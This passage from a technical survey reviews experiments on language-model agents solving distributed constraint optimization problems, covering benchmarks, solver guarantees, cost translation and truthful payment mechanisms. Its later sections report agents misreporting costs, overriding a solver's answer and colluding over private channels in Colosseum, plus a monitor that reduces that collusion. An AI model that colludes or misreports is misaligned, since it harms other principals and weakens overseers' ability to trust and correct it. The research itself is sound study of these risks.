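| Smallest cover | 2.90 | 2.35 | 3.29 | 2.83 | 3.68 |
| **Backtracking** | | | | | |
| Three colors | 2.35 | 3.15 | 2.02 | 3.47 | 2.38 |
| Most pairs | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.96 | 1.72 | 2.37 |
| Smallest cover | 2.90 | 4.23 | 2.77 | 3.97 | 1.54 |

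The errors are on a logarithmic scale. With three colors, the error is ln(1 + s²), where s is the number of clashes (neighboring pairs with the same color) beyond those in the best possible coloring. An error of 2.35 corresponds to about three extra clashes and 1.56 to about two, so pseudocode for the helper functions removed roughly one clash per network.

That improvement is just under two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, so it could be partly luck. The improvement in simple coloring, from 1.99 to 0.34, is much clearer. English descriptions of the helper functions reduced the average error in seven of the nine comparisons, more than any other kind of guidance.

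Full pseudocode increased the error in six of the nine cases, though in one by only 0.03. It more than doubled the error in simple matching. It helped most clearly in the smallest cover with backtracking, where it reduced the error from 2.90 to 1.54. Of the other two models, both small and older, Llama-3.1-8B generally improved with any guidance, while Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed.

The Python program, running the priority rule, solved every simple problem in the allotted rounds. The agents with full pseudocode had the same algorithm and the same number of rounds, but their errors on these problems were 0.76, 2.61 and 3.48, when following the algorithm exactly would have reduced them to 0.

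Rachmut and colleagues suggest that very detailed instructions interfere with a model's own reasoning, but they measured only the final answers, so their results don't show which steps went wrong. Another possibility is that an algorithm works badly when agents follow only part of it. For example, an agent gains nothing by waiting for a higher-priority neighbor to commit if that neighbor is following a different rule.

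The fork rule in *DPBench* worked much better than the priority rule with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fork rule fits in a few sentences, and an agent can apply it by looking at its own number and the forks beside it. The priority rule requires each agent to keep track of who has committed to what over several rounds. How faithfully agents follow a protocol may therefore depend on how much they have to track, although two experiments on different tasks can't establish this.

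### Why a nearly correct run loses the guarantee

The arithmetic error in the ADOPT example showed that one wrong step can lose the guarantee of the best plan. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of messages, and DPOP needed 610 for its largest meeting-scheduling problem. If a model got each message right 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 610 right in about 0.2 percent of runs. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would do so in 54 percent. Some mistakes would be harmless, but the algorithm gives the agents no way to identify which ones.

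A mistake can also produce a false proof that the duties conflict. Suppose the records have to be deleted by day 3 instead of day 2, and the agents run asynchronous backtracking. The original best plan, with the audit on day 1, the report on day 2 and the other two jobs on day 3, is still valid. The audit agent, which has already correctly ruled out a report on day 1, misreads its calendar and announces that no audit day works with a report on day 2. The report agent concludes that deletion on day 3 is impossible. This leaves the deletion agent with no days, so it derives the empty nogood and reports that no valid plan exists.

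The principals could catch this mistake if the agents also sent them the supposedly conflicting rules. The list would contain y < z, z < x and x ≤ 3, and anyone who tried y = 1, z = 2 and x = 3 would see that the rules are compatible.

Formatting errors in messages are easier to handle than errors in content. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that messages can be expected to match the required format only approximately, and only most of the time. Some *AgentsNet* agents produced badly formatted messages, but the software detected this and asked them to try again. A format check would not catch a well-formatted message that rules out the wrong day.

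Some guarantees can hold even when agents are unreliable. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) separates properties that designers can prove in advance, such as freedom from deadlock in message exchange, from those they can't, such as the correctness of a model's output. In *TraceFix* (2026), a program checks each protocol against every choice an agent might make at each decision point, however unlikely, so the safety guarantee doesn't depend on predicting the model's behavior. But the guarantee covers only the choices that the designers wrote into the protocol, and it doesn't show that the agents will find a good plan.

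### Do these agents behave like local search?

In a position paper, Picard and colleagues suggest that current systems of language-model agents often correspond to 1-optimal local search, which stops when no agent can improve the plan alone. They don't test this, but it fairly describes how the agents decide, since each one usually picks its own answer based on what it expects its neighbors to do.

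The agents' plans often fell short of 1-optimality. In the simple coloring task, an agent that clashes with a neighbor can always switch to a free group, so a plan with any clash isn't 1-optimal. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro left at least one clash in 38 percent of its coloring runs. In vertex cover, if leaving two neighbors uncovered carries a larger penalty than adding a coordinator, the 1-optimal plans are exactly the valid ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found one in 73 percent of runs. MGM would solve both problems every time if it had enough rounds.

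In other cases the agents do better than local search. For example, a network might have two groups of three agents, with every agent linked to the others in its group and a single link between the groups. If one group has chosen 0 and the other 1, every agent agrees with most of its neighbors, so no agent can reduce the number of disagreements alone and MGM would stop there. Language-model agents can propose one answer for everybody, and the best models reached consensus in nearly every *AgentsNet* run.

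Kyle and Dorothy fit the claim better. Their answer was stuck the way 1-optimal plans get stuck. Neither could form a pair alone, because each had to name the other, but together they could have fixed the plan immediately.

The quality guarantees for k-optimal plans therefore don't apply to a plan just because language-model agents have agreed on it. Someone first has to check that no agent can improve it alone. This check is easy because each agent needs only its own costs and its neighbors' final choices.

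### Newer models and more realistic tasks

Newer models have superseded most of those used in these experiments. *AgentsNet*, *SILO-BENCH*, *DPBench* and the guidance study all used models released by the end of 2025, and some were older or chosen because they were cheap to run. Some causes of failure may persist in newer models. A more capable model should make fewer arithmetic errors, but identical agents that move simultaneously will still need some way to avoid making the same choice.

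The closest evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of test, *CLASHarness* (October 2026), which measures how agents handle conflicts with one another while using computers. Claude Opus 5 passed 23.5 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.8 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 20.5 percent. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 11.4 percent. As in *AgentsNet*, partial success was much more common than full success, and Claude Opus 5's average score was 60.9 percent. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, and some of the failures may come from the difficulty of operating a computer.

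Another study from October, *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026), used the newer model gpt-6-luna, but its agents didn't have to agree by conversation. They proposed changes, and a fixed rule based on graph coloring selected which to keep.

The tasks in most of these experiments are also simpler than real obligations. In *AgentsNet*, for example, all the agents know the same rules, and a valid answer always exists. *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the records example. It uses a simulated factory in which agents schedule jobs at three levels: the plant, its areas and the work cells inside them. The agents share limits on energy, carbon emissions and capacity, and one agent's decision can cause another to exceed a limit much later.

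Wang and colleagues compared four ways of dividing authority. Central control was robust and needed little communication, but it handled harder problems poorly. A strict chain of command scheduled work more efficiently, but decisions at different levels were sometimes inconsistent. Letting cells bid for work was flexible but required many messages. When cells could refuse work and areas could reassign it locally, the agents were good at staying within the limits, but the factory as a whole handled disruptions less well.

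## Experiments that join language models to constraint solvers

Language models can read a contract, which the Python program that ran the priority rule without a mistake could not have done, but they make errors when they carry out an algorithm over many messages. Some researchers therefore have a language model turn its principal's instructions into variables, allowed values and costs, and have ordinary code run the algorithm. The proofs about ADOPT and DPOP then apply again, because the code carries out every step as written. But they apply to the constraints the model wrote, which may not match the instructions.

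### One instruction, several constraints

In the records example, suppose a principal writes, "Delete the records promptly after the report." A model could turn this into at least five different constraints. The plans below give the days for the audit, report, deletion and invoice, in that order.

| Reading | Constraint | Best plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete on a later day | z < x | (1,2,3,3) | 5 |
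| Delete on the next day | x = z + 1 | (1,2,3,3) | 5 |
| Delete on a later day, and each day of waiting costs 1 | z < x, plus a cost of x − z | (1,2,3,3) | 6 |
| Delete on the same day or later | z ≤ x | (2,3,3,3) | 1 |
| Preferably delete on a later day | A cost of 2 if z ≥ x | (2,3,3,3) or (2,4,3,3) | 3 |

The first three readings lead to the same plan, so confusing them would do no harm here. The fourth puts the report and the deletion on the same day. If the principal meant z < x, this plan breaks a duty, yet its low cost makes it look like an improvement. The fifth even lets the agents report a day after the records are deleted.

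A complete algorithm can't detect the mistake, because the theorems that guarantee its answer cover only the cost functions the agents were given. With z ≤ x, the root's totals in DPOP are (∞, 4, 1, 5) instead of (∞, ∞, 5, 6), and in ADOPT its bounds meet at 1, so both algorithms find the optimum of the wrong problem.

An overly strict reading also causes problems. Suppose the principal would accept deletion on the day of the report, but the model writes z < x. The firm's cost is then 5 instead of 1. If the regulator also demands deletion by day 2, the agents prove that no valid plan exists and ask someone to give up a duty, although (1,2,2,2) would satisfy everyone at a cost of 4.

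The report and deletion agents share this rule, so they could each translate it and compare the results before the search. That would catch a difference between the translations, but not an error both agents make, which is more likely if they use the same model. Picard and colleagues observe that models often write formulas with valid syntax but inconsistent meaning, for instance by misusing variables. Researchers have tried to correct these errors with automatic validation and human review. A validator can catch an undefined variable or a day outside the allowed range, but it would accept z ≤ x because that is a valid constraint, and only the principal can say whether it is the right one.

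### VL-DCOPs

*Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Mahmud, Benhamou Goldfajn and Zilberstein, 2025) introduced the visual-linguistic DCOP (VL-DCOP), in which agents receive instructions as text or images and have to infer the costs themselves. The paper distinguishes four types of agent.

| Type | What the model does | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
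| A0 | Nothing | Runs a classical algorithm on costs written by hand |
| A1 | Describes its constraints to its neighbors, then picks the best option in each round | Exchanges the choices and sometimes makes a random one |
| A2 | Negotiates a cost table with each neighbor | Runs a classical algorithm on the finished tables |
| A3 | Decides every step of the algorithm | Delivers messages and keeps a log |

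A1 agents don't settle on shared costs, so two neighbors can assign different costs to the same combination. A2 agents exchange proposed cost tables and revise them for a fixed number of rounds. If they still disagree, they can use the average or the larger cost, but averaging can weaken a hard constraint. If the deletion agent assigns a cost of 0 to deletion on the day of the report and the report agent assigns 11, the larger cost keeps the prohibition, while the average of 5.5 reduces it to a penalty that other costs could outweigh.

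Mahmud and colleagues built A1, A2 and A3 around a version of DSA, the local search with random moves, and tested them on three tasks. In two coloring tasks, each agent gets written instructions about which neighbors' colors to match or avoid. The agent's own color preferences are described in words in one task and shown in charts in the other. In the third task, agents schedule meetings from written time preferences. Each task had ten problems with 10 agents, 23 links between them and four options per choice. The table gives the average cost over the second half of each run for two of the four models.

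| Agents | Coloring, text | Coloring, charts | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, A1 | 88.1 | 90.2 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, A2 | 111.5 | 128.2 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, A3 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, A1 | 95.3 | 100.5 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, A2 | 103.3 | 102.2 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, A3 | 159.9 | 159.8 | 65.1 |
| DSA with handwritten costs | 74.9 | 68.4 | 48.1 |
| Random choices | 161.1 | 159.5 | 67.1 |

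A2 comes closest to the division of labor described above, yet it did worse than A1 in five of the six comparisons. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that inferring a cost table is harder for models than picking an option, which would mean that this division of labor gives the model the harder task.

A2 has one practical advantage. Its agents have agreed on numbers, so they can add them up and keep the best plan they find. For Llama, this lowered the cost of text coloring from 103.3 to 82.7. For GPT-4o-mini with charts, the plan they kept had a cost of 134.3, higher than the average of 128.2. The lowest-cost plan in a run can't cost more than the average, so the agents probably used their own faulty tables to choose which plan to keep.

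The A3 results show that DSA tolerates errors well. GPT-4o-mini simulated the algorithm perfectly for ten rounds, but later only about 65 percent of its decisions were correct. Its costs were still almost the same as A1's, presumably because DSA agents make random moves anyway and can correct a bad choice in the next round. Such errors would probably harm DPOP much more, because each agent sends its table only once.

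In a larger test with 50 agents on random networks, GPT-4o-mini's A1 agents had an average cost of 512.6, 21 percent higher than DSA's 422.5. The gap with 10 agents was similar, at 18 percent. Mahmud and colleagues also trained ModernBERT, a far smaller model, on 8,000 of DSA's decisions for each type of agent. As an A1 agent, ModernBERT matched DSA with a cost of 420.2, but it did much worse when the instructions differed from those in its training.

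DSA isn't a complete algorithm, so these experiments don't show what happens to a completeness guarantee after translation. DSA can miss the best plan even when its costs are right, which explains how GPT-4o-mini could beat the handwritten costs at scheduling meetings.

### CoLLAB

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein's *CoLLAB* turns this approach into a method for building benchmarks. The agents receive free-form instructions and talk to each other, while a hidden DCOP determines the cost of every plan, so researchers can compare the agents' plan with one from a classical solver. Researchers can scale up the environments by adding agents, making the decisions harder, giving instructions in other forms such as images, or increasing interaction with the surroundings.

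In *Terrarium*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran three sizes of GPT-4.1 on tasks from this line of work. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst plan a search could find, and 100 to the best.

| Model | Meetings, 10 agents | Smart homes, 8 agents | Matching outfits, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.1 | 66.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.8 | 65.4 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 72.8 | 77.4 | 58.0 |

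The largest model wasn't clearly better than the smallest, but scores varied widely between runs. GPT-4.1-nano often left choices unmade, and Nakamura and colleagues excluded those incomplete plans, which probably raised its scores. Two of the three models scored highest on the task with the most agents, so the number of agents alone doesn't determine how hard a task is.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a DCOP with a known best plan to measure how much collusion harms the group.

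### How much wrong inputs cost a solver

The effect of a wrong input is easiest to measure with an exact solver, because the solver adds no errors of its own. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, gave seven models 180 tasks. In some tasks, two agents chose a menu, and in others, three agents divided up jobs that needed limited resources. Each agent saw only part of the relevant information, and the agents had up to six rounds to talk and reach a decision.

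In some runs, agents could give a solver their estimate of the whole situation. The solver's answer would score 100 if its inputs were correct, so any lower score comes from errors in the estimate. For three models, the table shows the score of the solver's answer, the score of the agents' final decision, and how often that decision exactly matched the solver's last answer.

| Task and model | Solver's answer | Final decision | Exact match |
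|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, GPT-5.1 | 94.2 | 93.1 | 86% |
| Menu, GLM-4.7 | 94.2 | 89.8 | 71% |
| Menu, Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.3 | 25.3 | 28% |
| Jobs, GPT-5.1 | 96.7 | 76.1 | 0% |
| Jobs, GLM-4.7 | 78.1 | 64.4 | 12% |
| Jobs, Qwen3-Next-80B | 58.6 | 52.5 | 22% |

Wrong inputs lowered GPT-5.1's score in the job task by only about 3 points, but lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's by 41. The menu inputs were numbers that one agent or the other already knew, with no vague wording to interpret, yet the weaker model still lost more than half the available score.

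GPT-5.1 lost another 20 points because it never adopted the solver's exact answer in the job task. Wang and colleagues found that agents tended to redo the calculation themselves and propose something else. A system that needs the solver's guarantee should therefore carry out the solver's answer directly, or at least require agents to give a reason for any change.

Another of their experiments suggests that checking can repair many errors. In the job task, a single GPT-4.1-mini agent with all the information and the solver scored 44.8 when it made one decision. Several agents that each had all the information and could discuss the decision scored 96.3. No information was missing in either case, so the gain came from the extra discussion. A single agent might have done as well with more chances to check its work.

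### Asking for missing costs

Sometimes the instructions don't contain a cost at all. In an incomplete DCOP, some costs are unknown at the start, and the agents have to ask people for them while solving the problem. Picard and colleagues cite methods that reduce the number of questions without making the plan much worse.

The records example shows why agents may not need an exact number. Suppose nobody has told the invoice agent the cost, c, of a day 4 invoice. The best plan with deletion on day 3 costs 5, and the best with deletion on day 4 costs 2 + c, so day 3 is at least as good whenever c is 3 or more. If the principal has already said that a late invoice costs between 4 and 10, the agents can prove that day 3 is best without asking anything. If c could be anywhere from 0 to 10, they only need to ask whether a late invoice would cost at least 3.

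Mahmud and colleagues point out that older methods often use a fixed template to ask for a single number, which may not be how people naturally express a preference. A language model could ask in ordinary words and also learn the reason for the answer. But the question can itself reveal information, since asking about a threshold of 3 tells the invoice agent's principal how much the other agents would save if the invoice were late.

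The proof that the plan is best holds as long as the true cost lies in the range the principal gave. If the language model turns "a bit annoying" into a cost between 4 and 10, the proof depends on the model's guess being right.

### Learned estimates inside a solver

A neural network can also guide the search by estimating the cost of completing a partial plan. Picard and colleagues list the pretrained cost model of Deng, Kong and An (2022) among such learned approaches, and they suggest that a solver could use a language model's domain knowledge to choose which options to try first.

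Whether the guarantee still holds depends on how the solver uses the estimate. Suppose a network predicts that deletion on day 3 will cost 7, when the true cost is 5. If the solver uses predictions only to choose an order, it may try day 4 first and find a cost of 6. It still checks day 3, because it hasn't proved that day 3 can't be cheaper, and finds the best plan. The bad prediction only makes the search take longer.

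If the solver treats the prediction as a lower bound, it skips day 3 and returns a plan costing 6. This use is safe only if predictions never exceed the true cost, which training on examples doesn't ensure. If the network provably never overestimates by more than 2, the final plan costs at most 2 more than the best plan. The requirement for proving infeasibility is stricter, because the solver may not rule out any option based on a prediction.

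If the network only suggests moves and the agents calculate the gains from the actual costs, MGM still guarantees that the total cost never rises.

### One central model, or no model at all

Wang and colleagues also compared a single central model that had all the information with agents that conversed with each other. Without a solver, GPT-5.1 scored 91.7 in the job task as the central model and 80.3 in conversation. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 79.8 and 53.5. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, the gap was largest on the simpler menu task, where it scored 91.5 as the central model and 28.6 in conversation.

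The central model didn't always score higher than the conversing agents. In the job task, GPT-4.1-mini scored 40.5 alone and 49.7 in conversation, even though the conversing agents had to piece the information together. The central model had only one chance to decide, without the corrections that discussion can bring. If the principals allow their data to be pooled, the best option in these tests would be to give all the correct data to an exact solver, which scores 100 by definition.

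*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents with protocols that use no language model. Five agents had to schedule five meetings, one after another, in calendars with 16 slots. Each meeting had three participants, who might have to move private errands to make room. In the simplest protocol, IMAP, participants send the meeting's organizer their cost for every slot, and the organizer picks the slot with the lowest cost. The table gives results for errands with different costs. The extra cost is measured against the best possible schedule and covers only the meetings that took place.

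| Method | Meetings scheduled | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| IMAP | 100% | 0.32 |
| DSM, favoring low cost | 99.1% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 |
| SD-MAP | 63.1% | 3.64 |
| DSM, favoring privacy | 48.9% | 2.08 |

Code did better than the models when it shared costs freely and worse when it shared almost nothing. The comparison with IMAP is somewhat unfair because the language-model agents had instructions not to share their cost functions and to describe difficulty only in words. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints less often than the other models (6.3 percent against 29.2 percent), which may explain its high extra cost. Each team mixed several models, so a model's score depends partly on its teammates.

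Ordinary code can lose its advantage when time is short. When Rachmut and colleagues limited their backtracking program to the same number of rounds as the language-model agents, it could no longer guarantee the best answer, and some Gemini agents outperformed it.

### Whether stronger models will still need a solver

Picard and colleagues argue that distributed constraint research and language model research need to be combined. Distributed constraint algorithms offer guarantees, but people struggle to express their wishes as cost tables. Language models can interpret those wishes but have no built-in way to keep their decisions consistent. Picard and colleagues don't test their proposal.

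One suggestion is that code should calculate the gains in MGM while a language model decides which neighbors to ask or inform. Picard and colleagues expect only a modest benefit in such a simple algorithm, and a larger one where agents must decide which groups should optimize together. The split could even do harm in MGM, because if the model decides not to tell a neighbor about a gain, both agents may move at once, which can raise the total cost.

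The opposing view is that better models will coordinate well enough on their own. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025) had agents divide up destinations on a grid without a central planner. When given clearly structured numerical information, GPT-4.1 agents took nearly as few steps as an optimal solver's plan required. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation* (2026), language models settled conflicts over destinations better on average than a fixed rule that favored the agent with the lowest number. This held for all seven models, and failed trials fell from 37 to 9. However, both Llama models did worse than a simple greedy method, and the fixed rule was a much weaker baseline than an optimal solver.

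These results support using models alone when a good plan is enough, but not when agents must prove that their duties conflict.

A strong model could also write and run a solver itself. The model and the solver would still divide the work, but the model would choose the solver. The answer would still be only as good as the constraints the model entered, and an agent can enter only the constraints it knows. If the principals don't allow their agents to pool their constraints, the agents need compatible programs and an agreed message format, which a DCOP algorithm provides.

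GPT-5.1's tendency to overrule the solver is weak evidence about current models, especially since Wang and colleagues had turned off its internal reasoning. Newer models may use solvers more sensibly and make fewer translation mistakes. But even a skilled model can't tell from "promptly after the report" whether same-day deletion is acceptable, and a good one would notice this and ask.

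## Agents with goals of their own, in theory and in audits

A correct cost table is only useful if the agent that holds it reports it honestly. In the records example, deletion on day 3 is best if the cost of a day 4 invoice is above 3, and deletion on day 4 is best if it is below 3. Only the invoice agent knows that cost, so it can control which plan is chosen through what it reports.

The table shows four cases. Each plan lists the days for the audit, report, deletion and invoice, in that order.

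| True price of a day 4 invoice | Reported price | Chosen plan | Invoice agent's cost | Other agents' cost | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | (1,2,3,3) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | (2,3,4,4) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | (2,3,4,4) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | (1,2,3,3) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the true cost of a late invoice is 4, the invoice agent gets its preferred plan by reporting that cost honestly, and understating it only hurts the agent. If the true cost is 2, overstating it lowers the invoice agent's cost by 2 and raises the others' total cost by 3. ADOPT and DPOP would both prove that the resulting plan is optimal for the reported costs.

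The audit agent can also avoid day 1 by exaggerating its own cost, and the invoice agent can respond by reporting an even higher one. The plan then depends on which agent reports the highest cost.

### Constraints that cost each side something different

A standard DCOP gives each combination of choices a single cost and doesn't record who bears it. *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Grinshpoun, Grubshtein and colleagues, 2014) defines an asymmetric DCOP, in which each constraint has a separate cost for every agent involved.

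Suppose a report on the day after the audit requires overtime, which costs the report agent 5 and the audit agent nothing. Under the plan (1,3,4,4), moving the audit to day 2 would save the audit agent 3 and the deletion agent 1 in storage, but it would add 5 in overtime for the report agent, so the total cost would rise by 1. In a standard DCOP, the audit agent counts the full cost of every constraint it is part of, including the overtime, so it stays on day 1. If it counted only its own share of those costs, it would move to day 2.

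Grinshpoun and colleagues use this difference to explain how DCOPs relate to game theory. When both sides of every constraint have the same cost, an agent can lower its own cost only by lowering the total. A plan whose total no agent can lower alone is then also a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. When the two sides have separate costs, an agent can lower its own cost with a change that raises the total.

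Separate costs also break many existing algorithms. In synchronous branch and bound, an agent that adds its choice to a partial plan knows only its own cost for each constraint, so earlier agents have to add their costs before any agent can tell whether to drop the plan. As a workaround, each agent can keep copies of its neighbors' variables, with hard constraints that force the copies to match. Two agents with two options each then have 16 combinations instead of 4. Local search also gets stuck wherever the copies match, because changing any one variable violates a hard constraint. Grinshpoun and colleagues designed algorithms that avoid the copies.

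An asymmetric DCOP can represent a conflict of interest, but it doesn't give the agents a reason to be honest about it.

### M-DPOP and its payments

M-DPOP gives agents that reason by charging each one for the cost its preferences impose on the others. It combines DPOP with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a payment rule from economics. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025) gives the rule in terms of costs:

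payment of agent i = (the others' total cost in the chosen plan) − (the lowest total cost the others could have if i's costs were ignored)

In the original example, where a late invoice costs 4, the chosen plan is (1,2,3,3). The audit agent bears 3 for the early audit, and the deletion agent bears 2 if it pays for storage, so together they bear 5. If the agents ignored the cost of a late invoice, they would choose (2,3,4,4), which costs the others only 2. The invoice agent therefore pays 5 − 2 = 3. That is less than the 4 it would have lost on day 4, so it is still better off. The other three agents pay nothing, because the plan would be the same without their costs.

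Now suppose a late invoice costs only 2. If the invoice agent is honest, it invoices on day 4, bears the cost of 2 and pays nothing. If it claims a cost of 4, it avoids the cost of 2 but pays 3. Lying leaves it 1 worse off, which is also how much worse the plan becomes for the group.

This works in general because, if the others report honestly, an agent's cost plus its payment equals the plan's true cost to everyone, minus an amount the agent can't influence. The agent can therefore reduce what it bears only by helping the group find the plan with the lowest total cost, and the group needs the agent's true costs to find that plan.

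In a distributed algorithm, an agent could also cheat by tampering with its own payment calculation. The simple version of M-DPOP prevents this by running DPOP once with everyone and then once without each agent. The other agents ignore messages from the excluded agent, and each tells a trusted bank how much worse off the excluded agent's preferences make it. For the invoice agent's payment, the audit agent reports 3 and the other two report 0.

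Solving the problem so many times takes a lot of computation, so the full version reuses tables from the first run that the excluded agent couldn't have influenced. This avoided as much as 87 percent of the extra work in simulated meeting scheduling with up to 100 agents, but only about 20 percent in the densest auction problems, with 40 agents.

Petcu and colleagues proved that following M-DPOP is an ex-post Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by deviating from any part of the algorithm as long as the others follow it, whatever their private costs are. Under the central VCG mechanism, honesty is best even if the others lie. M-DPOP's guarantee is weaker because the other agents calculate the payments.

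### Where the payments stop working

The payments go to the bank, so the agents as a group lose money. In some of the problems that Petcu and colleagues studied, the loss was as much as 35 percent of the solution's total value. The bank can't simply hand the money back, because agents might then change their reports to get larger refunds.

Agents can also defeat the payments by colluding. Suppose again that a late invoice costs 2. With honest reports, the deletion happens on day 4. The invoice agent bears a cost of 2, and the audit agent pays 2 for avoiding day 1, so together they lose 4. If the invoice agent instead claims that a late invoice costs 10, and the audit agent claims that an early audit costs nothing, the deletion moves to day 3. Neither pays anything, because according to the reported costs neither has harmed anyone. Their only real cost is 3 for the early audit. The invoice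 agent saves 2 and can compensate the audit agent, which is worse off by 1. The pair gains 1, but the plan costs 5 instead of 4.

One principal could do the same by running several agents under different names, so M-DPOP requires reliable identities. It also assumes that a valid plan exists and that hard constraints are public. If the invoice agent invented a private duty to invoice by day 2, no valid plan would remain, and the formula would not produce a payment. Principals therefore need a way to check claimed duties, such as seeing the contract.

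A payment also has to matter to the agent. A language model has no use for money, but its principal does, so a payment can influence an agent that tries to keep its principal's total costs low. Petcu and colleagues suggest that a company could give employees a weekly allowance of artificial currency for scheduling meetings. The allowance would have no effect on an agent that only tries to finish quickly.

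*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The same model can report incompatible preferences under different prompts, so it may have no single true valuation for the VCG mechanism to reveal. The paper proves that, for such agents, there is always some assignment of prompts that makes honest reporting a losing strategy. The objection is strongest for agents that act on their own preferences. An invoice agent's principal has a true cost whatever the prompt, and the mechanism can still reward the principal for instructing the agent to report that cost.

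Auction experiments suggest that agents don't reliably find the honest strategy on their own. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid the item's value to the bidder. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) analyzed 21,990 plans that agents from four model families stated in auctions, most of them second-price. Errors were largest in plans that had no rule based on the item's value to the agent. Some changes to the auction's interface could steer the agents, but several had no significant effect on their bids. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested agents in a sealed-bid VCG auction and found that truthfulness depended on the model.

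### Colosseum's measure of collusion

A DCOP can also help researchers detect agents that pursue goals of their own. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues gave language-model agents a shared objective and measured whether a small coalition benefited at the others' expense. The agents routed hospital patients, divided up software tasks or scheduled meetings.

The basic measure is regret, the difference between the total reward of the best plan and that of the agents' plan. In terms of costs, the plan (2,3,4,4) in the original records example has a regret of 6 − 5 = 1. Nakamura and colleagues also calculate a regret for each agent:

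regret of agent i = (the most i could have earned by changing only its own choice) − (what i earned)

Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. If each outsider could have done 3 better and each member 1 better, the advantage is 2.

A DCOP makes these numbers easy to calculate because the total is a sum of small functions. To find out what would have happened if the invoice agent had picked another day, a program only has to recheck the penalty for a late invoice and the rule linking the invoice to the deletion, without rerunning the conversation. The agents also choose only once, so a bad result can't come from the delayed effects of an earlier move.

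However, individual regret can miss some harm. Under (2,3,4,4), the invoice agent has a cost of 4, but its regret is 0 because day 4 is its only remaining valid day. If the audit and deletion agents had arranged this plan between them, the loss would show up in the overall regret of 1 but not in the invoice agent's own regret.

### Results from nineteen models

The main experiment compared three conditions. In the control condition, all agents used one public channel. In the second, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, but nobody suggested they favor themselves. In the third, the pair had the private channel and instructions to maximize their joint reward. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

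| Change from the control condition | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first column are weak evidence of collusion, since about half of the 19 would probably show some increase by chance. Averaged over all the models, the private channel alone raised coalition advantage by 0.31, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment didn't detect an effect on the agents' actions. The average rating of their messages did rise, by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

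Even that rise may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. On one of the rating scales, a score of 2 still means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one private-channel example from Nakamura and colleagues, an agent says which task it is taking and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work. The design also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

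GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. With 50 test problems instead of 10, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they had chosen the model for its large effect in the first test.

Some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't benefit the coalition, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They examined this in Kimi-K2-Instruct agents instructed to collude. Letting the colluders act first didn't significantly improve their results, even though better options were available. The agents therefore seem to have failed to coordinate, and a more capable model might succeed with the same plan. An auditor who read only the messages would overestimate the damage, but the actions alone wouldn't reveal the intent to collude.

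An agent's role also affected how much harm a coalition could do. In the hospital task, coalitions instructed to lower the total reward raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.3 if they included the agent that controlled supplies. Without that agent, regret was between 0.13 and 0.2 for the GPT models and 0.07 for Kimi-K2-Instruct. In normal operation, it was between 0.04 and 0.09.

Monitoring reduced collusion. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 Mini agents instructed to collude, a second copy of the model read the private channel and publicly reported any coalition planning. Coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. These audits assume that the auditor already knows which agents might be colluding, and most of the tests used teams of identical models.

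### Terrarium, the testbed underneath

*Colosseum* runs on *Terrarium*, which records agents' messages on shared boards and lets researchers replace individual parts of the system, such as a model or a communication channel. In *Terrarium*'s own experiments, Nakamura and colleagues measured how much one hostile participant harmed a group of ten GPT-4.1-mini agents scheduling meetings.

| Condition | Average score out of 100 |
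|---|---|
| Normal operation | 81.8 |
| One hostile agent in the group | 81.7 |
| An outsider tampers with messages once | 80.8 |
| An outsider tampers twice | 80.6 |
| An outsider tampers three times | 79.1 |

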